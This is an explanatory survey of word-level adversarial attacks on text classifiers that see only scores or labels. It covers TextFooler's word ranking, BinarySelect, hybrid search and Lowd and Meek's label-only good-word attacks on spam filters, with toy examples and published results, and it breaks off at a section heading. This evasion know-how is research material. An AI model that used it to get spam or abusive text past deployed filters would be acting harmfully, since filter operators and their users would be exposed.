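# Word-level attacks on text classifiers that need only predicted labels

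## What a text classifier reveals to the people who query it

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. Companies use them to filter spam, flag abusive comments, sort news by topic and separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The class returned for a text is its label, such as "positive" or "spam". The classifier usually computes a score for every class, a probability or confidence, and returns the class with the highest score as the label. Spammers and abusive commenters benefit from wording that gets the wrong label but that people still understand. Most of them cannot inspect the classifier they want to fool, which is called the target model. They can only send it texts and see what it returns, which may be every score or just a label.

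In an invented example, a target model classifies the 11-word review "the plot is thin but the acting is superb and moving" by adding up word weights. "Superb" and "moving" weigh +2 each, "thin" weighs −1, and all other words weigh 0. The label is positive if the sum *s* exceeds 0. The score for the positive class is the logistic function of the sum, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), which is always between 0 and 1. Here *s* = 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so the label is positive and the score is 0.953. The review's margin, or how far it lies on its label's side of the decision boundary, is also 3, and an attacker has to reduce it to 0 to change the label. In real classifiers, a word's effect depends on its neighbours, but this simple model is enough to compare methods of attack.

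An adversarial text is an altered version of a correctly classified text that the classifier labels differently when it should not. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four kinds of constraint that an attacker may have to respect: the altered text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, stay close to the original in its characters, and look untampered with. Not every attacker needs all four. A pirated document, for instance, need not look untampered with, because the people who download it know that someone has doctored it and do not care. Sometimes a tiny change is enough. In one of the paper's examples, BERT, a widely used language model, changed its rating of "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" from negative to positive when "film" became "films".

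*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) describes word-level attacks as having two steps, finding the important words and then altering them. The first step is needed because there are too many possible versions of a text to search without it. With 50 candidate synonyms for each word, the 11-word example review has 51^11 possible versions, about 6 × 10^18, and most of them change words that hardly affect the label. An influential word is one whose removal or replacement moves the target model markedly towards another label. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) measured how much finding these words helps. Its attack, TextFooler, cut BERT's accuracy on short movie reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. When the attack picked words at random, with the same share of words changed and the same replacement method, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

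The second step uses synonyms so that the altered text still means the same to a reader. TextFooler takes a word's nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors built to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. It keeps neighbours with the same part of speech and drops any that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much. An attacker can do all of this without querying the target model. The first step does require queries, because the influence of each word depends on the target model and the attacker has to infer it from the model's answers.

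### Levels of access

An attacker learns the most from the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's output changes as each part of the input changes. Computing it requires the model's architecture and parameters. For the example review, the gradient is proportional to the word weights, so "superb" and "moving" stand out immediately, which completes the first step. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) point out in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* that outsiders rarely get this access to a deployed system. Any lesser access is called black-box access.

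A classifier may also return the scores of all classes, here 0.953 for positive and 0.047 for negative. Attacks that use these scores are called score-based or soft-label attacks. A score changes even when the label does not, so an attacker can delete one word at a time and see how far the score drops.

A service may also return only the score of the predicted class. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) studied such a partial-information setting for image classifiers in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. The attacker loses nothing if there are two classes whose probabilities add up to 1, because 0.953 for positive implies 0.047 for negative. But with ten classes, the attacker can't see which class came second, and so which wrong label is easiest to reach.

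At the next level down, the attacker sees only the label, which for the example review is the word "positive" with no number. Attacks that work from this are called label-only, hard-label or decision-based. Saxena notes that without scores, nothing directly indicates that a replacement was a good one unless it flips the text's label by itself.

In the most restrictive setting, which Moraffah and Liu (2024) call blind in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, the attacker sees no output from the classifier. The attacker can either rewrite the text without feedback or develop the attack on a substitute model, one that the attacker owns and can inspect, and then send the result to the real target. Maheshwary and colleagues object that a substitute is expensive to train and that the approach relies on adversarial texts carrying over from one architecture to another.

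Researchers disagree about how much classifiers usually reveal in practice. Moraffah and Liu consider scores the most common output, while Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *LBA* that most real services withhold them.

### Target models and test texts

Published attacks mostly target the same few models. WordCNN is a small convolutional network that processes windows of three, four and five words. WordLSTM is a recurrent network that processes the text word by word in both directions. BERT, in its usual version, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Its developers trained it on large amounts of general text, and attack researchers then adapt it to each task. Qwen2.5 is a family of large language models. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used the version with 1.5 billion parameters in a zero-shot setting, where the researchers prompt the model for a class number,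 and a fine-tuned setting, where they first train it on the task. On the Yahoo texts described below, Qwen2.5 chose the right class 23.7% of the time zero-shot and 64.0% of the time after fine-tuning.

The test texts come from six public datasets. Lengths differ slightly between papers, which clean and sample the texts in their own ways.

| Dataset | Texts and classes | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
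| MR | Sentences from movie reviews, positive or negative | 18–20 |
| SST-2 | Sentences from movie reviews, positive or negative | 8 |
| AG News | News headlines with descriptions, four topics | 43 |
| Yahoo | Questions with answers, ten topics | 150–151 |
| Yelp | User reviews, positive or negative | 133–152 |
| IMDB | Long movie reviews, positive or negative | 215 |

### Success rates and the limits behind them

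The number that papers put forward is the success rate: the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an accepted altered version with a different label. The word "accepted" carries most of the weight. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, spell it out as four conditions on an altered text X′ of an original X with label *y*:

*f*(X′) ≠ *y*,  Pert(X, X′) ≤ ρ,  Sim(X, X′) ≥ τ,  Q ≤ B.

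The target model *f* must return a different label. The share of words changed (Pert) must stay under ρ, the semantic similarity (Sim) above τ, and the number of queries (Q) within the budget B. In the main experiments, ρ is 10%, τ is 0.9 and B is 1,000.

Success rate has more than one definition. Saxena subtracts the accuracy after the attack from the accuracy before it, which gives TextFooler 86.0 − 11.5 = 74.5 percentage points against BERT on MR. Most papers divide this difference by the original accuracy, which gives 74.5 / 86.0 = 86.6%.

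The perturbation rate is the share of a text's words that an attack changes. Changing "superb" and "moving" in the example review alters 2 of its 11 words, or 18%. Maheshwary and colleagues discard texts with more than 25% of their words changed, so this one would pass their limit, but Chen and colleagues would reject it. A limit can rule out every attack on a short text, since changing one word in an 8-word SST-2 sentence already alters 12.5% of it. Liang and colleagues therefore sampled only SST-2 sentences of more than 10 tokens (words and punctuation marks).

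An attack that changes a low average share of words is not necessarily careful, because researchers compute the average over successful attacks only. On Yahoo, against fine-tuned Qwen2.5, the full method of Chen and colleagues succeeded on 56.5% of texts and changed an average of 4.4% of the words in those texts. A simplified variant succeeded on 27.3% and changed 3.4%. They attribute the variant's lower share to its succeeding only on fragile texts, where a few changes almost anywhere are enough to change the predicted label.

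Semantic similarity is meant to measure whether an altered text keeps the original's meaning. The usual method turns both texts into vectors with a sentence encoder and takes the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. This is a rough proxy for shared meaning. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler had changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in MR to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When Jin and colleagues asked human judges whether altered MR reviews were similar to the originals, the average was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale where 4 means "agree".

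They then tightened TextFooler's limits without changing its search or the BERT models it attacked. Replacement words needed a similarity of at least 0.9 to the originals, sentences needed at least 0.98, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. The attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp.

The query budget is the number of texts the attacker may submit to the target model for one attack. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) sets out the convention that an attack counts as failed once the budget runs out. Queries cost money, and a stream of near-identical texts may attract attention. Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on MR with three budgets, and it succeeded on 13.7% of reviews with 50 queries, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150. A budget can also hide how many more queries a more successful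 search needs. Under TextFooler's own limits, Morris and colleagues compared its search with a genetic algorithm, which recombines altered texts over many rounds. The genetic algorithm succeeded more often (95.0% against 91.1%) but needed 3,226 queries per text, compared with 77 for TextFooler's search.

Two tests of LeapAttack, a label-only attack from 2022, show how misleading an isolated success rate can be. Both used BERT, MR and a budget of 100 queries. Guo and colleagues report 93.6% success with 17.0% of words changed, while Liang and colleagues report 37.6% with 5.0%. Guo and colleagues counted any changed label within the budget as a success and tried to reduce the share of words changed afterwards. Liang and colleagues capped that share, with a base cap of 10%. The cap probably explains most of the gap, though the two groups also attacked separately trained copies of BERT. Some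 of the extra successes may not be classifier errors, because the altered words may have changed the sentiment that a human reader sees. When Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to classify MR reviews that LeapAttack had altered, the volunteers chose the original label only 67.5% of the time.

### Why single deletions usually leave the label unchanged

Suppose an attacker deletes words from the example review to find out which ones are influential.

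| Deleted | Sum | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.953 | positive |
| "thin" | 4 | 0.982 | positive |
| "superb" | 1 | 0.731 | positive |
| "moving" | 1 | 0.731 | positive |
| Any other single word | 3 | 0.953 | positive |
| "superb" and "moving" | −1 | 0.269 | negative |

An attacker who sees scores can delete each of the 11 words in turn and learn that "superb" and "moving" support the label, "thin" counts against it, and the rest have no effect. If the classifier returns only labels, the same 11 queries all return "positive", because the margin is 3 and no single word contributes more than 2. The attacker therefore cannot tell "superb" from "the". Replacing a word with a synonym of weight 0 has the same effect as deleting it, so synonyms do not help here.

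Real texts seem to behave similarly. To flip BERT's predictions, TextFooler changed an average of 16.7% of the words on MR, or about three words in a 20-word review, and 22.0% on AG News, or about nine words in 43. TextFooler does not always find the smallest change, and some texts, like the advice to skip the film, flip after one word is changed. But an attacker who can see only labels should expect most first probes to leave the label unchanged.

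The obvious next step is to try pairs of words, but the number of queries grows quickly with the length of the text. The example review has 55 pairs, and exactly one of them changes the label. A 20-word MR review has 190 pairs, more than any of the three query budgets Guo and colleagues allow for that dataset, and a 152-word Yelp review has 11,476. Many texts need three or more changes.

Single deletions do become informative once the margin is small. Removing "superb" from the example review leaves a sum of 1. Deleting "moving" now changes the label, and deleting any other word does not, so an attacker can identify the influential word from the label alone. A boundary text is one close enough to the decision boundary that changing one influential word changes the label. A label-only attacker needs a boundary text, and has to find one without knowing beforehand that "superb" was the word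 to remove.

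## Ranking words from scores: TextFooler and its successors

An attacker who sees scores can rank the words by how much the score drops when each one is deleted, and so does not need a boundary text. For the example review, this takes 12 queries, one for the intact text and one with each of the 11 words deleted. "Superb" and "moving" tie for first with drops of 0.22, and "thin" comes last with a drop of −0.03.

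### Early deletion tests

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, tried this on a classifier that sorts short descriptions into 14 classes such as film, company and building. They took a 70-word description of a television series and replaced one word at a time with as many spaces as it had letters, because some classifiers react to the layout of a text. The score for "film" fell from 95.5% to 53.3% without "television" and to 68.6% without "British". People then had to write the alterations by hand, which took about 15 minutes per text.

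Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, automated both steps in an attack called DeepWordBug. One version replaces each word in turn with the "unknown" entry that a model uses for words outside its vocabulary, and records the change in score. Another scores the text from each word onwards, with and without that word, and compares the two. In both versions, the number of queries is proportional to the length of the text. DeepWordBug then misspells the top-ranked words, which turns most of them into "unknown" for a word-level model.

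Both papers also ranked words by gradients, and the comparison shows that an attacker with only scores loses little or nothing. Liang and colleagues found that about 80% of the phrases most typical of each class were the same under both methods. Gao and colleagues attacked a WordLSTM on Yelp reviews with at most 30 character edits per text. Its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 88.4% when they chose words by gradient, to 37.8% when they used the "unknown" test, and to 95.4% when they chose at random. The gradient probably did badly because it predicts the effect of a very small change, whereas a misspelling replaces the whole word with "unknown", which is the change the test measures.

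*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea to long documents and commercial services. It submits each sentence separately, discards those whose label differs from the document's, and starts with the highest-scoring one. It ranks that sentence's words by how much the score falls when each is deleted. For each word, it tries four character-level changes and one replacement with a similar word, and keeps whichever lowers the score most. On IMDB reviews, it succeeded every time against the sentiment services Amazon and Microsoft offered at the time, while DeepWordBug succeeded on 68.1% and 56.3% of reviews respectively. TextBugger also changed fewer words, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to its selecting changes by score, whereas DeepWordBug selects them at random.

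### How TextFooler ranks words

TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, became the standard score-based attack on words. Let *p*(X, *y*) be the score that the target model gives to class *y* for text X, and let X∖*w* be the text without the word *w*. If the label is still *y* after the deletion, the importance of the word is the drop in score:

I(*w*) = *p*(X, *y*) − *p*(X∖*w*, *y*).

If the deletion changes the label to another class *z*, TextFooler adds the rise in the score of *z*:

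I(*w*) = [*p*(X, *y*) − *p*(X∖*w*, *y*)] + [*p*(X∖*w*, *z*) − *p*(X, *z*)].

With two classes, the extra term never changes the order of the words. It doubles the drop for words whose deletion flips the label, but these already have the largest drops, because only their deletion takes the score below 0.5. With more classes, the term can change the order. Suppose a classifier scores a news item 0.50 for business, 0.40 for technology and 0.10 for sport. Deleting one word lowers business to 0.40 and technology to 0.35, so the label stays the same and the word's importance is 0.10. Deleting another word lowers business only to 0.42 but raises technology to 0.48, which changes the label. Its importance is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16, so it ranks above the first word despite its smaller drop.

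After ranking, TextFooler removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar. By then it has already used queries to score them. Six of the example review's 11 words are stop words ("the" and "is" twice each, "but" and "and"), so an attacker who removed them first would need six queries instead of twelve.

### How TextFooler chooses replacements

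TextFooler then goes down the list. For each word, it collects up to 50 synonyms whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the original word's, and applies the part-of-speech and sentence-similarity filters described earlier. It submits the text once with each synonym that passes. If any of them change the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that lowers the original label's score most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if the list runs out before the label changes.

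Suppose three synonyms of "superb" pass the filters, and the classifier gives "excellent" a weight of +2, "fine" +1 and "grand" 0. The three queries return 0.953, 0.881 and 0.731, so TextFooler keeps "grand". Next it tries two synonyms of "moving". "Touching", with weight +2, leaves the score at 0.731. "Stirring", with weight 0, lowers the sum to −1 and the score to 0.269, which changes the label to negative. The attack has used 17 queries, 12 to rank the words and 5 to replace two of them.

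Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on 1,000 texts per dataset. The table shows the results against BERT. The paper gives only the total number of queries, so the split is an estimate based on one ranking query per word, plus one for the intact text.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Success rate | Words changed | Total queries | Ranking | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% → 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 | 21 | 145 |
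| AG News | 94.2% → 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 | 44 | 313 |
| Yelp | 97.0% → 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 | 153 | 674 |
| IMDB | 90.9% → 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 216 | 918 |

Ranking takes 12% to 19% of the queries here. Its share is larger when the attack needs fewer queries to fool the target model. Against WordCNN on IMDB, TextFooler reduced accuracy from 89.2% to zero with 524 queries per text, and ranking accounted for about 41% of them.

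The sentence-similarity filter makes the attack use more queries, even though it discards candidates before the attacker submits them. When Jin and colleagues switched it off, the average on MR fell from 166 queries to 131, and BERT's accuracy after the attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. The synonyms that pass the filter are probably weaker, so the attack has to try replacing more words.

TextFooler also did better than older attacks. Against a WordLSTM on IMDB, it succeeded on 99.7% of texts and changed 5.1% of the words. Jin and colleagues compare this with 86.7% and 6.9% for TextBugger, the figures Li and colleagues report for its gradient-based version. The comparison is loose because each group trained its own target models, but it is further evidence that an attacker with scores can succeed without gradients.

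### BinarySelect: searching by halves

One query per word is a lot for a long review in which only a few words matter. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, instead remove each half of the text in turn, select the half whose removal lowers the score more, and repeat on that half until one word is left. The first search of a text of *n* words takes about 2 log₂ *n* queries.

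In the example review, removing "the plot is thin but the" raises the score to 0.982, and removing "acting is superb and moving" lowers it to 0.269. BinarySelect therefore searches the second half. Removing either "acting is superb" or "and moving" gives 0.731, and the published procedure breaks ties by taking the right-hand part. Two more queries single out "moving", for a total of seven including the one for the intact text. BinarySelect stores all these scores in a tree, so it can go back to "acting is superb" and find "superb" with two more queries. It finds both influential words with nine queries instead of twelve.

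The saving is much larger on long texts. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, BinarySelect needed an average of 17.2 queries to find one word and 57.0 to find ten, while deleting each word in turn took 230.6. On AG News, where texts are shorter, finding ten words took 35.9 queries, compared with 39.5 for deleting each word in turn.

But BinarySelect often finds different words from full deletion. The word that full deletion ranked first was missing from BinarySelect's top ten in 255 of 1,000 AG News texts and 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews. Ten randomly chosen words missed it in 647 and 921. One likely reason is that the effects of words in the same half can cancel out. If a half contains one word of weight +2 and another of weight −2, removing that half leaves the score unchanged, and the search skips a word it should have found.

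Ghosh and Rusert tested how this affects an attack by combining each way of finding words with the same simple replacement step, which tries every synonym listed in WordNet, a lexical database. The table gives BERT's accuracy after the attack and the average number of queries per text.

| Dataset | Most words the attack may change | Deleting every word | BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 15 | 62.6%, 125 queries | 64.4%, 127 queries |
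| AG News | no limit | 23.1%, 196 queries | 24.2%, 214 queries |
| Yelp | 15 | 47.2%, 222 queries | 52.6%, 150 queries |
| Yelp | no limit | 4.6%, 372 queries | 5.2%, 415 queries |
| IMDB | 15 | 54.4%, 317 queries | 70.0%, 173 queries |
| IMDB | no limit | 3.8%, 578 queries | 4.8%, 746 queries |

With a limit of 15 words, BinarySelect uses fewer queries than deletion on the long reviews but leaves BERT more accurate. Without a limit, it uses more queries than deletion on all three datasets, because a search that visits every word also queries all the larger segments that contain them. This roughly doubles the number of queries for finding words.

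The results for other limits allow a fairer comparison. On IMDB, BinarySelect lowered BERT's accuracy to 53.7% with 268 queries when it could change up to 30 words. Deletion needed 317 queries to reach about the same accuracy, 54.4%, but with a limit of 15 words. BinarySelect thus used 15% fewer queries but with a limit twice as high, which is a poor trade-off for an attacker whose text has to stay close to the original.

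### Hybrid and dynamic selection

The best method depends on how many words an attack will have to change, which the attacker does not know in advance. Ghosh and Rusert calculated how many queries this knowledge would save against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on IMDB. Deletion used 407 queries per text and BinarySelect 526, while always choosing the better method for each text would have used 341. Choosing based on the target model's score for the original text took about 420, more than always using deletion.

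Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, combine the two methods within one text. Their hybrid method splits the text into N parts, keeps the part whose removal lowers the score most, and splits again until the part is at most 10% of the text. It then deletes the remaining words one at a time. With N = 3, a 200-word review shrinks to parts of about 67, 22 and 7 words. The three splits take nine queries, and testing the remaining words takes seven or eight more. A sentence-level version starts by removing whole sentences, so that the first split does not cut a sentence in two.

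The dynamic method still splits the text down to single words but adjusts N to the text's length. Belde and colleagues sorted a separate set of texts into five length ranges and found the N that needed the fewest queries in each. For IMDB, the best N was 3 for reviews of up to 600 words, 2 for 600 to 800 words, and 6 above that. A last variant uses these values of N in the hybrid method.

They attacked six models with WordNet synonyms and no limit on the number of words changed. The results below are for IMDB, and query counts are averaged over successful attacks only. GPT-2 and Llama 3 are generative language models used here as classifiers.

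| Method | DistilBERT | GPT-2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting every word | 99%, 425 queries | 90%, 593 queries | 98%, 430 queries |
| BinarySelect | 98%, 484 queries | 90%, 652 queries | 98%, 547 queries |
| Hybrid, N = 3 | 98%, 392 queries | 98%, 475 queries | 100%, 427 queries |
| Sentence-level hybrid, N = 3 | 98%, 362 queries | 98%, 443 queries | 97%, 454 queries |
| Dynamic | 98%, 456 queries | 98%, 552 queries | 98%, 497 queries |
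| Dynamic and hybrid | 99%, 395 queries | 69%, 463 queries | 98%, 415 queries |

Belde and colleagues report a best reduction in queries of 25.82%, but their example, from 484 queries to 362, uses BinarySelect as the baseline. Compared with plain deletion, the reduction on DistilBERT is 15%, and the share of words changed rises from 7% to 9%. The hybrid reduces queries by almost nothing on Llama 3, and against GPT-2 on Yelp reviews it needed slightly more than deletion (367 versus 355). The dynamic method alone beats deletion only on GPT-2 in this table. Success rates on GPT-2 vary by 29 percentage points, which is odd because an attack with no word limit can eventually try every word, so the order should not matter that much.

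The hybrid did save queries on short texts. On single-sentence movie reviews, it cut the average number of queries against GPT-2 from 49 to 38, while the success rate stayed at 95%. The sentence-level version needed 53 because it gains nothing by removing the only sentence.

### Finding words and replacing them without scores

All these methods save queries only on finding which words to replace, so how much they reduce the total depends on how many queries the replacement step uses. In the WordNet attack on IMDB with a limit of 15 words, about 231 of the 317 queries went on ranking, so a better search could save many of them. TextFooler tries many more synonyms per word, and would still need more than 900 queries to BERT per IMDB review even if a substitute model did all its ranking.

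Choosing replacements carefully can take far more queries than that. Belde and colleagues also ran two older score-based attacks, PWWS and CLARE, against DistilBERT on IMDB. PWWS used 1,498 queries per review and changed 5% of the words, while CLARE used 29,460 and changed 1%. Ranking the words in a review of average length by deletion takes only 216 queries, so most of the rest must have been used to choose replacements.

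Hiding the scores disrupts both steps. When TextFooler tries "excellent", "fine" and "grand" in place of "superb", a label-only service returns "positive" all three times, so the attacker has no reason to prefer "grand". Without "grand" in place, substituting "stirring" does not change the label either.

BinarySelect narrows the search slightly more than deletion does. Removing "acting is superb and moving" changes the label to negative and removing the other half does not, so two queries leave five words to search. But the label stays positive when the attacker removes only "acting is superb" or only "and moving", so the attacker can't tell which part to search next.

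## Ranking words from labels near the decision boundary: spam filters in 2005 and TextDecepter in 2020

In 2005, Lowd and Meek published two papers on spam filters that showed how an attacker can find a boundary text and use it to identify influential words from labels alone. In *Adversarial Learning*, they asked how few changes are enough to get a given message past a filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they looked for lists of words that a spammer could add to any message.

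### Good words

Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. The naive Bayes filter derives each word's weight from its frequency in spam and in legitimate email. The maximum entropy filter fits all the weights together to predict the label. Both filters are linear, so they add up word weights and compare the sum with a threshold, like the classifier in the example review. Messages above the threshold count as spam, so a "good word" has a negative weight. The spammer sees only whether a message sent to a test account gets through.

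The spammer needs one accepted message and one blocked message to start. The attack turns the accepted message into the blocked message, one word at a time, first removing words that the blocked message lacks and then adding words that only the blocked message has. The filter's label must change at some point. The last accepted version and the first blocked version differ by one word, so both are usually close to the decision boundary.

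In the First-N attack, the spammer then adds dictionary words to the barely blocked message, one per query. If the filter accepts the message, the added word is a good word. The attack stops once it has found N good words.

Best-N also compares how strong the good words are. The spammer first finds some spammy words by adding words to the barely accepted message and seeing which ones get it blocked. The spammer then adds a spammy word to the barely blocked message and tests which good words still get it through. Suppose the barely blocked message is 0.1 above the threshold and the spammy word adds 0.5. A good word of weight −0.3 leaves the message blocked, while one of weight −0.8 gets it through. By repeating this with other spammy words, the spammer can separate strong good words from weak ones without seeing any scores.

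The table shows Lowd and Meek's estimates of how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter. The numbers in brackets are the average queries needed to find those words.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 words (0) | 149 words (0) |
| First-N | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

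Without feedback, the spammer has to guess which words are good. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their messages with them. Choosing words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked far better, but the result depended on the source. With words from Reuters news articles, the spammer needed 112 against naive Bayes and 735 against maximum entropy. With words from Usenet, a set of early online discussion groups, the spammer needed 257 against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. The table uses the better source for each filter. A spammer without feedback would not know which one that was, so the table understates how much feedback helps.

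The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter, missing 31% less spam, but it was easier to attack with feedback because its weights were more extreme. Its strongest good word alone cancelled 63% of the margin of the median blocked message, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

Whether tens of thousands of queries are worthwhile depends on how often the spammer can reuse the list. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test emails to get 10 million messages through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

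They also considered having the filter give inconsistent answers as a defence, but a spammer can repeat queries and average out random errors. Making more errors near the boundary could even help the spammer, since inconsistent answers would show that a message is close to it. Retraining on attacked messages worked much better. Word lists from First-N reduced the amount of spam blocked by 62.5% for naive Bayes and 99.8% for maximum entropy, but after retraining, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. This only helps if the operator can retrain the filter faster than spammers can find new words.

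### A guarantee for linear classifiers

A spammer may care more about changing one message as little as possible than about building a reusable list of words. Lowd and Meek proved that, in this case, a spammer can use labels alone to find a set of changes at most twice as large as the smallest one that works. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, where each feature is the presence or absence of a word.

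The search starts from an accepted message and treats it as the spam message plus a long list of changes. It undoes any change if the filter would still accept the message without it. It also tries to replace any two changes with a single new one. The search stops when neither step is possible. Since 2021, label-only attacks on neural classifiers have also started from a text beyond the decision boundary and worked back towards the original.

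The factor of two follows from a short argument. Suppose the spam message has margin G and the smallest successful set has *m* changes. Together they reduce the margin by at least G, so the best of them reduces it by at least G/*m*. Suppose also that the search has stopped with more than 2*m* changes. Each of these reduces the margin and is needed, because the search would otherwise have undone it. Removing any one therefore leaves at least 2*m* changes that together reduce the margin by less than G. If 2*m* of these are grouped into *m* pairs, at least one pair reduces the margin by less than G/*m*. The search could have replaced that pair with the best change from the smallest set, so it would not have stopped. The full proof also handles changes that appear in both sets.

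The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The classifier is linear, and each feature is either present or absent.
- The attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them.
- The attacker has one blocked and one accepted message to start from.
- Every change costs the same.

An attacker who replaces words in a review has few of the spammer's advantages. Neural classifiers are not linear, and the replacements have to be synonyms of words already in the text, whereas a spammer can add any word from the dictionary.

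Lowd and Meek proved that, even for a linear classifier, deciding whether a given word can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. A word with a tiny weight can change the label only if other words bring the sum to within that weight of the threshold, and there may be no quick way to find such a combination. The spammer can ignore these words, because finding a good set of changes does not require knowing every weight.

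In tests on the same Hotmail data, the search did better than its guarantee. With 23,000 English words to choose from, the median number of changes was 23 for naive Bayes and 10 for maximum entropy. More than half of the results were within 17% of the smallest possible number of changes, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words reduced these medians to 25,000 and 10,000 but required a few more changes.

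These figures exclude the runs that never found a boundary text, 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. Those runs failed because the simulated spammer could change only words in the message body, and other features, such as those from the headers, decided the label.

### Binary search on the example review

Lowd and Meek's first step changes one word per query until the label flips. Binary search finds a flip faster. In the example review, an attacker can delete words from the left until nothing remains. The intact review is positive and the empty text is negative, because a sum of 0 does not exceed 0, so the label must change somewhere in between. The attacker can find that point by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range.

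| Words deleted from the left | Remaining text | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the whole review | 3 | positive |
| 11 | nothing | 0 | negative |
| 5 | "the acting is superb and moving" | 4 | positive |
| 8 | "superb and moving" | 4 | positive |
| 9 | "and moving" | 2 | positive |
| 10 | "moving" | 2 | positive |

The label changes at the 11th deletion, which identifies "moving". The attacker then removes "moving" from the original review and checks the label of the rest. It is still positive, with a sum of 1, so the attacker repeats the search on the ten remaining words. Four more queries show that the label changes when deleting "superb" reduces the text from "superb and" to "and".

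This takes 11 label queries: one for the original, one for the empty text, four for each of the two searches, and one for the check between them. With scores, ranking the words by deletion takes 12 queries and BinarySelect takes nine. None of these counts includes a final query to confirm that changing both words flips the label. For this review, hiding the scores hardly increases the number of queries needed to find the influential words.

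### Why real texts are harder

The example is easier than most because only two words have positive weights. Suppose the review ended with "today", which had a weight of 0.1. The text "today" would be positive and the empty text negative, so the search would return "today" instead of "moving". A word that flips the label of a short fragment may hardly matter in the full text. Real classifiers may also give the empty text the same label as the original. The attacker then needs some other text with a different label, as Lowd and Meek's spammer does.

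Redundancy causes a similar problem. If a long review has ten favourable words of equal weight, the search finds them one at a time, from last to first. Even if their weights differ, it finds them roughly in order of position, so the attacker does not learn which to replace first.

Words also interact. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" are favourable together, but removing "never" turns the sentence into a complaint. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) measured how common such effects are. They hid random sets of words in 160 movie reviews, recorded how DistilBERT's output for the positive class changed, and tried to predict the change by adding up a fixed weight for each word. This explained about 83% of the variation for reviews of 8 to 15 words, but only 63% for reviews of 128 to 255 words. Including pairs of words raised the figure for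 the shortest reviews to 96%. Random hiding removes about half of the words, so an attack that changes only a few may run into fewer interactions. However, the search from a full text to an empty one also goes through texts with many words removed.

After finding the influential words, an attack must still replace them, and replacing a word with a synonym usually shifts the margin less than deleting it. Deleting "superb" lowers the sum by 2, but replacing it with "fine", which has a weight of +1, lowers it by 1. A text that flips after two deletions may therefore need more than two replacements, or may not flip with any replacement.

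Even the best search also needs a minimum number of answers from the classifier. Suppose six words in a 200-word review are the right ones to change and the attacker has no idea which. There are about 82 billion ways to choose six words out of 200, and each yes/no answer can at best halve the possibilities. The attacker therefore needs at least 37 answers, because 2^36 is about 69 billion and 2^37 is about 137 billion.

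Reaching this minimum requires queries for which both answers are equally likely. Far from the boundary, the answer is almost always the original label. If the attacker can predict an answer with 99% certainty, it carries an average of only

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits,

compared with 1 bit for an even chance. At this rate, finding the six words takes about 450 queries on average, even with the best possible use of every answer. Boundary texts are valuable because their labels are hard to predict.

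Prior knowledge also reduces the number of queries. If the attacker can narrow the 200 words to 60 without querying, about 50 million combinations remain and the minimum number of answers drops from 37 to 26. TextDecepter, the label-only attack by Saxena, relies on both boundary texts and prior knowledge.

### How TextDecepter works

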